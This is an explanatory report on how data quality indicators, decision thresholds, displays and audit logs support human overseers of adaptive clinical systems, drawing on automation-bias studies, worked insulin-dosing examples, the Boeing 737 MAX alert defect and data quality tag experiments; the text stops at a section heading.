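# Data Quality Indicators and Audit Logs in Human Oversight of Adaptive Systems

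## How a supervised adaptive system works and what its overseer needs

An adaptive system is software, or a machine that runs on software, whose settings or underlying model change in response to new data while it is in use. A program that advises hospital staff on insulin doses is adaptive if its advice shifts as glucose readings come in. Some adaptive systems carry out their own changes. A supervised system only proposes changes, and none takes effect until a person, called the overseer, has decided on it. The overseer can accept, modify or reject each proposal. Modifying and rejecting both count as overrides.

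Human oversight suits work in which a wrong action can injure someone, and the EU's AI Act requires it for systems classed as high-risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between a human in the loop (approving each decision), on the loop (watching and stepping in on exceptions) and over the loop (setting goals and reviewing overall performance). Approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow, and it turns into rubber-stamping when cases come in quickly.

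Two aids are meant to keep the overseer's approval meaningful. A data quality indicator, displayed beside the proposal, measures how fit the input data is to support that proposal. An audit log is the ordered, protected collection of decision records and system events. Each decision record contains the proposal, what the overseer saw, what they decided and when.

### One turn of the loop

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) simplifies the interaction between an advising system and a human decision-maker to four steps, repeated for each case. An input *x* arrives. The system suggests an action, *h*(*x*), which may be wrong. The person makes a decision, *u*, and acts on it. An outcome *r* follows, and its value depends on the action taken, the best available action (unknown at the time) and the resources used to make the decision, such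 as time. In an adaptive system, a developer or an automatic process may then use the stored inputs, decisions and outcomes to change *h*.

The outcome is known only for the action the overseer took. If a nurse cuts a proposed insulin dose from 8 units to 5 and the patient does well, nobody learns how the patient would have done on 8 units.

The Li-Walk gait trainer is an example of this loop. *A Multimodal Therapist-Supervised Robotic Gait-Training Platform with Phase-Synchronized Infrared Thermal Biofeedback* (Calabrò, Crespantini and colleagues, September 2026) describes a treadmill joined to a motorised hip and knee exoskeleton, a harness that carries part of the patient's weight, and a software assistant for the physiotherapist. The therapist first sets the unloading, walking pattern, speed and guidance force. While the patient walks, the machine measures interaction force, joint range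 and step rate, and the assistant combines these with the patient's profile and the session settings to make suggestions. A rule layer keeps the suggestions within limits chosen by the therapist. The design also includes a component that looks up patients with similar profiles and their session histories. The therapist then accepts, modifies or ignores each suggestion.

The assistant cannot change the treatment settings itself. This matters most when the therapist is busy, because a suggestion the therapist ignores has no effect. In a system that applies its proposals unless someone objects, a distracted overseer would let the change go through. However, some of Li-Walk's actions happen without anyone's approval. A force sensor at the patient's hip triggers each pulse of an infrared lamp that warms the leg on that side.

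Much of what the therapist would need to judge a suggestion does not exist yet. The developers plan a structured audit trail but have not built one. Confidence displays and a detector for patients unlike those in the database are only candidates for a later version, and the rules for handling missing data are still undecided. Calabrò and colleagues list automation bias among the hazards and note that a suggestion can stay within the set limits and still be wrong for a particular impairment. Nobody has tested the machine on patients. The assistant contains no trained statistical model, and its pilot database holds no clinical cohort. One author works for the manufacturer. Li-Walk is therefore useful as a worked-out design, but it provides no evidence that therapists would catch a bad suggestion.

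### Why last month's judgement may no longer hold

Overseers learn a system by using it. After some months, for example, a doctor knows roughly which of the system's advice to accept and which to question. An update can make that knowledge wrong without any sign on the screen.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game. Online workers judged whether 150 objects were defective, with help from an assistant that was right 80% of the time. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could also look up the true answer for no gain or loss. Accepting everything earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so the only way to make money was to learn where the assistant failed, for instance on blue squares. After 75 objects, some workers got a new version that was right 85% of the time. When the new version's errors were a subset of the old ones (only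 small blue squares, say), earnings rose. When it failed on objects the old version had handled correctly, workers did worse than those who had kept the less accurate assistant.

The game was deliberately artificial so that no worker could have expertise in it, but ordinary retraining also introduces new errors of this kind. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reoffending, credit risk and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version always scored better overall, but it got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the first version had got right, depending on the task and the type of model. This increase in training data is larger than in most routine updates, so these figures probably overstate the usual disruption.

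Freezing the system would not solve the problem, because the world it works in keeps changing. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that replaces its records software. The same facts now arrive in a different format, and a model trained on the old format starts to misread them. Developers can repair the model occasionally, monitor it constantly and update it separately, or update it continuously from new data. With continuous updating, there may be no particular day on which an overseer could be told to relearn how the system behaves. Hatherley calls the resulting difficulty update opacity. For example, a doctor enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The doctor has no way to tell why they differ, and the newer one is not necessarily better.

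Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe a hypothetical case in stroke care. New scanner firmware alters the images, so the provider retrains the model on recent cases, and overall accuracy improves slightly. The system now recommends transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients, but nobody has warned the emergency staff. Telling users about every update would overwhelm them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. The provider measures each version on a fixed set of properties, such as accuracy and stability across patient groups, and informs users once its distance from the version first deployed exceeds a set value. Because each version is compared with the first, a series of small updates can together trigger a notice. Nobody has tried the rule in a clinic, and the properties and threshold have to be chosen for each case.

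Bad data also does more lasting harm in a system that learns. Suppose a batch of glucose sensors reads too high for a week, and the nurses notice and correctly cut the proposed insulin doses each time. If the next round of training uses their decisions without recording that the readings were false, the model may learn that a high reading calls for a small dose. It will then propose too little insulin for later patients whose high readings are accurate.

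*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls the underlying pattern a model feedback loop, in which training data depends on decisions that people made from the model's earlier predictions. If a warning leads clinicians to prevent the harm it predicted, the records show high-risk patients doing well, and updating the model on those records may discard the signal that made the warning useful. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* treats this problem as unsolved. The overseer's decisions can enter the model quickly. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a radiology platform where radiologists label and correct new scans, and their corrections feed retraining in near real time. A careless approval in such a system can affect patients whom the overseer never sees.

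### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is visible. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, it leads to errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. An approval step can stop only errors of commission, because in an omission the software has proposed nothing to reject. People develop this bias because they miss signs of a problem or believe the system's judgement is better than their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable for the result.

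Wrong suggestions can greatly reduce readers' accuracy. The clearest estimate in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product was simulated and the experimenters chose its error rate, so the figures do not apply directly to a working clinic.

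Not everyone defers this much. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment mainly with nurses, contrasts its results with an earlier study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice. Participants in the pilot accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they reported trusting these less than the correct ones. Surveys of how much overseers trust a system are therefore a poor guide to how they act on its proposals.

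### Good data is not the same as a confident model

A hypothetical insulin-dose adviser shows the difference between data quality and model confidence, which is the system's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right. A patient has just eaten an orange, and juice on her finger raises a fingertip glucose reading to 310 mg/dL when her true level is 120. The adviser proposes a large dose with 96% confidence. That confidence may be reasonable for patients whose glucose really is 310, but it doesn't account for the juice. Another patient has a clean laboratory result and a complete record but started steroid tablets that morning. Confidence is low despite the good data, because few patients in the training data had just started steroids. The nurse should repeat the first patient's measurement and think harder about the second patient's treatment. She couldn't tell which to do from a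 single score that combined data quality with confidence.

A better model might lower its confidence when an input looks corrupt. *Decision-centered wearable biosensors for personalized rehabilitation* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends models that fall back gracefully instead of forcing a prediction from a bad signal. The review still treats signal quality and model confidence as separate checks before any automatic adjustment. When the evidence is unreliable, it recommends that the system adapt less, call for a clinician or enter a safe state. It also recommends tracking calibration, firmware and lost connections, so that equipment faults are not mistaken for changes in the patient. These principles are the review's own synthesis, and nobody has validated them as a framework.

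Suppose the hypothetical adviser makes 1,000 proposals in a quarter, and a panel of specialists later determines which were wrong. Grading the data behind each proposal is a separate problem, so this example takes the grades as given.

| Data behind the proposal | Proposals | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 800 | 32 | 4% |
| Poor | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 82 | 8.2% |

A fifth of the proposals rest on poor data, and these include 61% of the wrong ones. A nurse who accepts everything lets 82 wrong doses through. Rejecting every proposal that rests on poor data would stop 50 of them, but it would also reject 150 correct proposals and leave the other 32 errors. On average, one in 4 proposals that rest on poor data is wrong, compared with one in 25 that rest on good data, so careful checking is much more useful for the first group. Without an indicator, the nurse knows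 only the overall error rate of about one in 12 and has no reason to check one proposal more carefully than another.

### What people want from a log

An indicator may help an overseer while they are making a decision, and the log is used afterwards. Rose, Clemens and colleagues (2026) make the usual case for keeping a log in *Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization*. In their design for medication advice, clinicians may accept, modify or reject each recommendation, and the system documents every override and modification, along with errors and adverse events. The design is conceptual and has not been trialled, so the benefits they expect from the record are untested.

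They expect the log to support later review, model refinement and accountability. In the insulin example, a reviewer could use the log to check how many of the 50 wrong proposals on poor data the nurses accepted, and whether they took longer over those than over the rest. Developers could compare overrides with what happened to the patients and correct the model where the nurses were right. If a patient came to harm, the hospital could find out who approved the dose, which version of the adviser proposed it, and what was on the screen at the time.

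## Measuring the quality of the data behind a proposal

The insulin example sorted proposals by whether they rested on good or poor data but did not explain how to tell the two apart. Heinrich et al. cite a definition of data quality as agreement between the data a system presents and the real world. Nobody can check that agreement directly when making the decision, because the readings are the only evidence of the patient's true glucose level. Software can only check for signs of trouble, such as gaps, old values, impossible jumps or conflicts with a second source.

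### What the standards provide

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the 5259 series on data quality for machine learning. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (ISO/IEC, 2024), lists 23 quality characteristics, including accuracy, completeness and representativeness, and gives measures for them. Parts 1, 3 and 4 cover terminology, management and processes. Part 5 (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers governance, and Part 6, a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2026), suggests charts for displaying measurement results.

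Most of the measures are ratios, *X* = *A*/*B*, where *B* is the number of items a requirement applies to and *A* is the number that meet it. Part 2 ties acceptance criteria to the intended use of the data, so each organisation has to set its own pass marks. It also has to work out how to count *A*. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, report that this is why few people use the measures. One measure, for example, counts "syntactically accurate" values without explaining how to recognise one. Jung and colleagues wrote software that computes 20 of the measures, using limits set by an expert or learned from a clean reference dataset.

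ISO/IEC allow the same measures for training data and for production data, the data a system receives in use, but the results mean different things. The quality of the training data affects every proposal from a given version of the model and changes only when developers retrain it, while the quality of production data can change from one proposal to the next. A hospital may have excellent documentation of the training data while a patient's sensor has been disconnected since noon. Clean readings also cannot make up for gaps in the training data, as with the patient who had just started steroids.

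### Tests for one input

The table gives a test for each dimension that matters when someone has to decide. The limits are invented for illustration.

| Dimension | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Readings received ÷ readings expected | 270 ÷ 288 in a day = 94% |
| Timeliness | Age of the newest reading ≤ limit | 4 minutes old, limit 15: pass |
| Plausibility (range) | Lowest credible value ≤ reading ≤ highest | 310 mg/dL, range 40 to 400: pass |
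| Plausibility (rate of change) | Change ÷ minutes between readings ≤ limit | 60 mg/dL in 5 minutes = 12 per minute, limit 5: fail |
| Consistency | Difference between two sources ≤ tolerance | Sensor 180, fingertip 120, tolerance 25: fail |
| Signal quality | Agreement between two detectors ≥ limit | 0.77, limit 0.7: pass |
| Distance from training data | Mahalanobis distance ≤ limit | 6.3, limit 3: fail |

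To measure completeness, the software should compare the number of distinct measurement times with the number of readings expected. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025) points out that if it counts rows instead, duplicates can make up for missing readings in the total. For example, if a phone sends 100 readings twice, the copies can hide 100 missing readings.

The timeliness test in the table checks what ISO calls currentness, which is whether data is the right age. ISO uses "timeliness" for the delay between an event and the arrival of data about it. Both matter when a sensor goes offline. A phone that reconnects after two hours may deliver a batch of old readings all at once, so the test has to use the time of measurement rather than the time of arrival.

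Range limits need to be set carefully because illness can produce real extreme values. *Activity Type Effects Signal Quality in Electrocardiogram Devices* rejected heart recordings with an average rate below 30 or above 240 beats per minute, or with an average that changed by more than 10 beats between successive windows. *Improved Confidence-Interval Estimations Using Uncertainty Measure and Weighted Feature Decisions* set the range at 40 to 180 for adults wearing sensors. *Towards a machine-learning assisted non-invasive classification of dengue severity* accepted only 45 to 120 for people with dengue fever. That range would exclude a true heart rate of 130, which the other two ranges would accept. Serious illness often speeds up the heart, so a narrow range risks discarding true readings from the sickest patients.

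A range check can also miss large errors. Jung and colleagues divided half the values in two numeric columns of a hospital dataset by 100, as if someone had recorded them in the wrong unit. The range score did not change, because the shrunken values still lay between the lowest and highest values in the reference data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score based on each value's distance from the median fell by 0.20, and the score for similarity between the column's whole distribution and the reference fell by 0.38. Comparing distributions requires a batch of values, so it suits a weekly check of incoming data better than a check on one proposal.

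Some errors show up only when the software compares one value with another. When Jung and colleagues replaced values with others from the same column, each new value was valid in itself, and the result of a check against the list of known values barely changed. A measure that had learned which values go together across columns fell by 0.89. An insulin adviser can make a similar comparison by checking the sensor reading against a fingertip reading or a laboratory result. A disagreement shows that at least one source is wrong, but not which. In the earlier case of the patient with orange juice on her finger, the sensor would have been right.

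### Signal quality

A signal quality index assesses the signal itself, whereas the tests so far use numbers a device has already extracted from it. One well-documented index, bSQI, applies to the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity in which each beat normally produces a sharp spike. It compares the beats that two detectors, working on different principles, find in the same stretch of recording. *Flexible Composites Based on PEDOT:PSS for Environmentally Friendly Electrocardiography Electrodes* explains that noise affects the two detectors differently, so close agreement suggests a clean signal. The index is commonly calculated as the number of beats both detectors found, divided by the number of distinct beats found by at least one.

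Suppose one detector finds 12 beats in ten seconds and the other finds 11, with 10 in common. Together they found 13 distinct beats, so the index is 10/13, or 0.77. *Activity Type Effects Signal Quality in Electrocardiogram Devices* used ten-second windows and rejected those that scored below 0.7, so this window would pass. The dengue study used a similar index for a light-based pulse signal, but it divided by the first detector's count alone and required 0.9. The same detections would then score 10/12, or 0.83, and fail. A cut-off is therefore only meaningful for the formula and type of signal that its developers tested.

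Agreement between two detectors does not prove that either is right, since a regular artefact could mislead both. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* notes a related circularity in some indices, which engineers use to judge whether a signal is good enough for beat detection even though the indices themselves need a beat detector to work.

### Distance from the training data

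An input can be accurate and still be unlike anything in the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, *D*, measures how far an input lies from the average training case, allowing for how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is the list of input values, *μ* is the list of training averages, and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair of features.

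Suppose the patients in a training set weigh 80 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and take 40 units of insulin a day, with a standard deviation of 12. Heavier patients tend to take more, and the correlation is 0.8. Two new patients each weigh 110 kg, but one takes 64 units a day and the other takes 16. All of these values are two standard deviations from their averages, so a range check would treat both patients alike. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlation, is 2.1 for the patient on 64 units and 6.3 for the patient on 16. If the training data follows a bell-shaped distribution, about 11% of training patients lie further out than 2.1, and practically none lie beyond 6.3.

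The patient on 16 units may be very sensitive to insulin, and measuring again would not change that. Like model confidence, the distance should therefore stay separate from the data quality scores. The distance can also miss unusual patients when the training data forms separate groups. If a model was trained on small children and large adults, a mid-sized teenager could be close to the average but unlike anyone in the data.

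### A sensor that misses the nights

The glucose sensors in *Impact of diverse aerobic exercise plans on glycemic control* took a reading every 5 minutes for 14 days. A sensor on that schedule should produce 12 × 24 × 14 = 4,032 readings. If 3,145 arrive, the data are 78% complete.

That is enough by the usual standard in diabetes care. In *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation*, an international panel (Battelino, Danne and colleagues, 2019) recommended at least 70% of the data from 14 days. *Beyond Glycated Hemoglobin*, a study of carbohydrate-counting lessons, applied this rule and analysed baseline reports with as little as 77% of the data, so it would have accepted this record too.

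Now suppose that all 887 missing readings fall in the eight night hours.

| Period | Expected | Received | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day (16 hours) | 2,688 | 2,688 | 100% |
| Night (8 hours) | 1,344 | 457 | 34% |
| Whole record | 4,032 | 3,145 | 78% |

The adviser proposes a larger dose of basal insulin, the long-acting kind that works through the night. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Beyond Intensive Insulin Therapy in Type 2 Diabetes* recommends reviewing overnight trends for patients on basal insulin and warns against raising the dose if overnight glucose is already near target. Two thirds of the night readings are missing, so the record gives little support for the larger dose. The lunchtime readings are complete, so missing data would not weaken a proposal to change the lunchtime dose.

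A record could still barely pass the 70% rule if the sensor lost 1,209 readings, all at night, leaving only 10% of the night readings. The panel chose the rule for a different purpose. Battelino and colleagues report that 14 days with more than 70% of the data correlate strongly with three months of average glucose and time in range. The correlation is weaker for low glucose in type 1 diabetes, and they suggest that some patients may need around four weeks of data to assess it. Low glucose is the main danger of an excessive overnight dose. A 2017 consensus list included separate figures for day and night, but the shorter 2019 list left them out.

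Even the 34% figure doesn't show when the gaps occur. The 457 readings could come from almost five complete nights, or from the first 2 hours and 43 minutes of every night. In the second case, there are no readings of the patient's glucose at 4 a.m. on any of the 14 nights. Measuring the longest gap or the coverage for each hour would reveal this.

Filling the gaps by drawing a line between neighbouring readings would raise completeness to 100% without adding any measurements, so a completeness score should count only measured readings. *The Data Hospital* (Scheurer, Porzel and colleagues, 2026), a design for a data-checking tool, argues that generated values like these need their own flags and quality indicators.

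Quality scores therefore have to cover the data that a particular proposal depends on. For a simple rule, developers can list the required fields, hours and minimum counts for each type of proposal. A trained model may use the whole record in ways that are hard to trace. In that case, developers can run the model twice, filling in the missing readings first with low but credible values and then with high ones. The missing readings matter little if the proposed dose barely changes, but a change from 10 units to 16 shows that the proposal depends heavily on them.

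### Combining the scores

Suppose the overnight proposal scores 0.34 for completeness, 1.00 for timeliness, 0.99 for plausibility, 0.95 for consistency and 0.97 for signal quality. The lowest score shows that the data are incomplete, even though the average of 0.85 looks good.

With equal weights, a single dimension can lower the average only by its share of the total weight. If four out of five scores are perfect and the other is zero, the average is 0.80. With ten dimensions, one zero would leave an average of 0.90, so adding checks makes a fatal fault harder to see. Giving a dimension more weight helps only partly. In the overnight example, completeness would need more than 28% of the total weight to bring the average below 0.80.

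Some systems average their quality indices, and others reject data that fails any single check. *Robust detection of heartbeats using association models* averaged two ECG indices, one of which could only be 0 or 1. A signal that scored 1 on that index and 0.2 on the other would get 0.6. *Non-contact vital-sign monitoring of patients undergoing haemodialysis treatment*, which read the pulse from video, let a single failed check rule out a heartbeat. If the patient moved too much in any frame of a beat, that beat was invalid, however good the rest of the signal looked.

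Averaging across data fields hides faults in the same way. In a second experiment, Jung and colleagues introduced errors into synthetic patient records used to predict falls, and averaged each quality measure over the 36 affected columns. At the highest error rate, the model's ability to rank patients by risk dropped from 0.88 to 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The measure that detected misspelt diagnosis codes dropped by only 0.025, because most of the 36 columns had missing values rather than misspellings.

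Taking the lowest score has drawbacks too. If six independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of good inputs, together they will flag 26% of them (1 − 0.95⁶), and overseers may stop paying attention to the flags. The scores are also on different scales, so 0.8 for completeness may be harmless where 0.8 for signal quality is serious.

Separate scores preserve the most information because they show what is wrong and how to fix it. For example, a stale reading needs to be taken again, while missing nights require more nights of data. A long list of scores takes time to read, so a reasonable compromise is to let a few critical checks block a proposal on their own and show the remaining scores separately.

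A score can't be calculated when the data for it is missing, such as when the patient has had no fingertip test to compare with the sensor. Jung and colleagues leave such a score undefined rather than set it to zero, and Scheurer and colleagues would mark the dimension as not assessable. The overseer needs to see that label because an average of the remaining scores could look identical to one from a patient whose sensor and fingertip test agreed.

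### When to proceed, warn or withhold

Developers should base a threshold on evidence about when proposals go wrong. This evidence comes from adjudicated cases, which are past proposals that independent experts or later outcomes have shown to be right or wrong. Developers group these cases by quality score, calculate the share of wrong proposals in each group, and choose the least harmful response.

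The hypothetical adviser made 1,000 proposals, of which 82 were wrong. Suppose that accepting a wrong dose causes a loss of 20 units through harm, and an extra check causes a loss of 1 unit through the time it takes. A nurse who sees a warning carries out that check and catches half of the wrong proposals. If the system withholds its proposal, the nurse works out a dose from scratch, for a loss of 5 units, including the nurse's own mistakes. If a share *p* of proposals is wrong, the average loss per proposal is 20*p* without a warning, 1 + 10*p* with a warning, and 5 if the proposal is withheld.

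| Quality score | Proposals | Wrong | Proceed | Warn | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 60 | 27 (45%) | 9.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 140 | 23 (16%) | 3.3 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 15 (5%) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Above 0.9 | 500 | 17 (3%) | 0.7 | 1.3 | 5.0 |

Under these assumptions, the system should warn when more than 10% of similar proposals have been wrong and withhold when more than 40% have. This means warning below a score of 0.7 and withholding below 0.5. The 0.5 threshold is uncertain because it is based on only 60 cases. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 58%, and if it is below 40%, a warning would be better than withholding the proposal. Developers should check both thresholds on later cases that they did not use to set them. They should separately test the assumption that warned nurses catch half the errors, because people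 may ignore warnings.

A stricter threshold discards some good data. *Real-Time Quality Index to Control Data Loss in Real-Life Cardiac Monitoring Applications* describes a pulse index with a threshold at which almost every detected beat was real, but one beat in ten was missed. That loss may be acceptable when averaging heart rate over an hour, but not when looking for occasional irregular beats.

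Some faults, such as readings that belong to another patient, justify withholding a proposal however much harm withholding does on average. The screen should then give the reason, for example "No overnight dose proposed: 34% of night readings received", and the remedy. A blank space makes people more likely to fail to act when they should. Withholding a proposal also leaves the current dose in place, and that dose may be dangerous. If the patient might be having low glucose at night, someone needs to check by other means.

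A system can treat "no change" as a normal result. Rezaee and Boccagno (2026), in *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support*, ran an AI agent eight times on one author's sleep and activity data. The agent could change phone reminders without approval. In its first three runs it changed nothing, recording that the patterns were unclear or the data too thin. It then added one walking reminder and did not change it in the last four runs. Each run saved a record, so a reader could tell a decision to do nothing from a crash. The trial showed that the procedure runs but did not test whether the agent's decisions were right.

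### When the indicator is wrong

A miscalibrated sensor can pass nearly every test. If one always reads 30 mg/dL too high, its readings still arrive on schedule, stay within range and change smoothly. A true level of 110 appears as 140, which is common in the training data, so the Mahalanobis distance is small too. Jia and colleagues list several reasons a wearable sensor that was accurate in a short bench test can later go wrong, including build-up of biological material on its surface, drying gel, displaced electrodes and ageing.

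Only an independent measurement can expose a constant offset. A second sensor from the same faulty batch would not help, because it could share the error. A single comparison may not be enough either. If sensor and fingertip glucose readings normally differ at random with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL, one difference of 30 mg/dL could be chance. The average difference over nine pairs has a standard deviation of only about 5 mg/dL, so an offset of 30 mg/dL would be clear.

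An indicator can also go out of date when the model changes. Suppose an early version of the adviser relies mostly on average glucose, and retraining makes it rely more on overnight readings. An indicator that still measures completeness over the whole record will show a passing 78%, although the gap in overnight readings now matters much more. If the share of wrong proposals in the 0.7 to 0.9 band rises from 5% to 15%, proposals in that band should carry a warning, but the old thresholds won't trigger one.

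The reference data raises a similar problem. Jung and colleagues point out that a check based on known values accepts wrong values that appear in the reference data and rejects correct values that are missing from it. If developers refresh the reference data with a week of readings from faulty sensors, the same fault will then look normal. If they never refresh it, the indicator will keep flagging types of patient that the model has since learned to handle. Each new version of the model therefore needs a new check of its indicator, using recent adjudicated cases and verified reference data.

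Withholding proposals that score below 0.5 makes it harder to check whether a later version of the system handles such cases better, because experts see no new ones. The system can still compute and store these proposals without showing them, along with their quality scores, so that experts can judge a sample later.

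## Showing data quality beside a proposal and testing whether it helps

A quality score helps a patient only if the nurse notices it, understands it and makes a better decision because of it, so a display can fail even when the score is sound. Designers have to choose how much detail and explanation to show, in what form and when. Users' preferences can guide these choices, but designers have to test users' decisions to find out whether a display works.

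### Choices in the display

Separate marks for each input show the nurse what is wrong, while one overall mark is quicker to read. Designers can combine the two by showing the worst result among the critical checks and letting her open the full list.

A number, such as 34% for the night readings, gives more detail than a traffic light, but the nurse has to know what counts as low. With a traffic light, someone has already made that judgement by choosing where green ends and amber begins. But the light hides differences between scores within a band and exaggerates small differences between scores on either side of a threshold.

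*The Impact of Data Quality Tags on Decision-Making Outcomes and Process* (Price and Shanks, 2011) describes interviews with nine people who made data-heavy decisions at work. They compared numbers, ranges, symbols and words as ways to show data quality. They preferred a traffic light that signalled by position as well as colour, with the plain label "accuracy". Position also helps readers who can't tell red from green. An earlier paper, *The impact of data quality information on decision making* (Chengalur-Smith, Ballou and Pazer, 1999), compared a two-level rating with a whole-number score, but the result was inconclusive.

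The interviewees also wanted to know what a rating meant and how it was determined. One of them would not trust any rating without that explanation. An overseer's screen can show a short reason beside the rating and link to the full method, since the nurse needs the method only once.

The screen can show the quality mark before the proposal, beside it or after it. A nurse who first sees "16 units" may start from that number and look for reasons to accept it, and would then have to change her mind if a warning followed. If she first learns that most of the night readings are missing, she can decide how far to rely on the proposal before she sees it. But showing the mark first adds a step, and most patients' data are fine. A reasonable starting point is to show the mark beside the proposal when every check passes and before it when a critical check fails.

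### A missing alert on the Boeing 737 MAX

The absence of a warning can mean that the data passed the check or that the check never ran. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had this problem. Two vanes near its nose measure the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing's design included an "AOA Disagree" alert to tell the pilots when the two sensors disagreed. An insulin adviser makes the same kind of check when it compares a glucose sensor with a fingertip test.

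The alert could not appear on most of the aircraft that Boeing delivered, so their pilots would have seen no warning even if the sensors disagreed. Claims Journal (2019) reported that the alert worked only on aircraft with an extra display of the sensors' position, which most airlines had chosen not to buy. According to Business Jet Traveler, a House of Representatives investigation put the affected share at about 80% of the fleet.

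Boeing's experts decided that the defect did not affect safety, and the company planned to fix it in the next software update. House Transportation Committee Democrats (2022) wrote that Boeing disclosed the problem only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed. Their letter quotes Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), who said that safety regulations did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to be "installed and functional" on every 737 MAX.

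The case does not show that a working alert would have saved anyone. In both fatal crashes, Lion Air in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines in 2019, a false reading from one sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down. The FAA said pilots had other ways to detect a failed sensor, and Claims Journal called it unclear whether the alert would have made a difference. In *DeFazio, Larsen, and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*, from the House Transportation Committee Democrats, members of Congress said they had highlighted the alert as a failure of accountability, not because they believed it was a safety issue.

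A hospital can guard against the same fault with little effort. The display needs different marks for "passed", "failed" and "not checked". After installation and after each update, someone should feed the system data with a known fault and check whether the warning appears on every type of screen in use. Testing only the best-equipped version would have missed Boeing's defect.

### Experiments with data quality tags

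A data quality display may work and still leave decisions unchanged. From 1999 onwards, researchers tested this by adding ratings, called data quality tags, to tables of options such as flats to rent. They compared the choices of people who saw the tags with those of people who did not, and counted the tags as used if the most popular choice differed between the two groups. They also measured agreement, the share of a group that made its most popular choice, but neither measure shows whether a choice was right.

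Chengalur-Smith, Ballou and Pazer used paper tasks with few options and found that data quality tags changed choices only in some conditions. Fisher, Chengalur-Smith and Ballou (2003), in *The Impact of Experience and Time on the Use of Data Quality*, found that people used the tags more as they progressed from novice to professional. Price and Shanks report that the early studies agree that people use tags less when the task is complex or when they have little experience. The usual explanation is that they already have too much to take in. This is a problem for safety displays, which would be most welcome to new staff and in difficult cases.

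Whether data quality tags change a choice also depends on how people compare options. Under an additive strategy, each option earns points for every attribute, so a low rent can make up for a long commute. Under elimination by attributes, people sort the options by the most important attribute and use the next one only to separate ties. Shanks (2001), in *The Impact of Data Quality Tagging on Decision Outcomes*, found that tags changed choices under elimination but not under the additive strategy. Shanks and Tansley (2002), in *Data quality tagging and decision outcomes*, built both strategies into software. Tags changed the most popular choice in only one of their four comparisons, again under elimination. In the additive version of the simple task, people took longer with tags but chose the same option.

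An additive total doesn't show what each attribute contributes, so it is hard to see how the ranking would change without the doubtful attribute. Many automated proposals have the same problem. A nurse who sees only "16 units" can't tell how much of that figure depends on the missing night readings.

Price and Shanks suspected that poor design had weakened the earlier tags, which carried a single number and a one-word label. They ran a new experiment using tags with traffic lights, which their interviewees had preferred, and a written explanation. Sixty-two postgraduate students each chose a flat from a database of 100. In the versions with tags, commuting time had a red light and every other attribute had yellow or green. The researchers had built the database so that using the tags would make the otherwise best-looking flat less appealing.

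| Strategy | Tags | People | Chose the most popular flat | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | No | 15 | 12 (80%) | 4.14 |
| Additive | Yes | 16 | 8 (50%) | 6.38 |
| Elimination | No | 14 | 7 (50%) | 5.29 |
| Elimination | Yes | 17 | 6 (35%) | 6.47 |

Under each strategy, the same flat was the most popular with and without tags. Agreement on it was lower among people who saw tags, but chance could explain the difference. The only statistically significant result was that people who saw tags took 54% longer under the additive strategy (*p* = 0.046). The paper gives no unit for the times.

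With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a large effect. Even the drop from 80% to 50% was not significant, so the lack of a clear change in choices is weak evidence that tags do nothing. The result for time is not strong on its own. The experiment had eight distinct tests, and if they were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about a third of the time. The slowing is more believable because Shanks and Tansley had already found it under the same strategy.

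### Why people used data they knew to be weak

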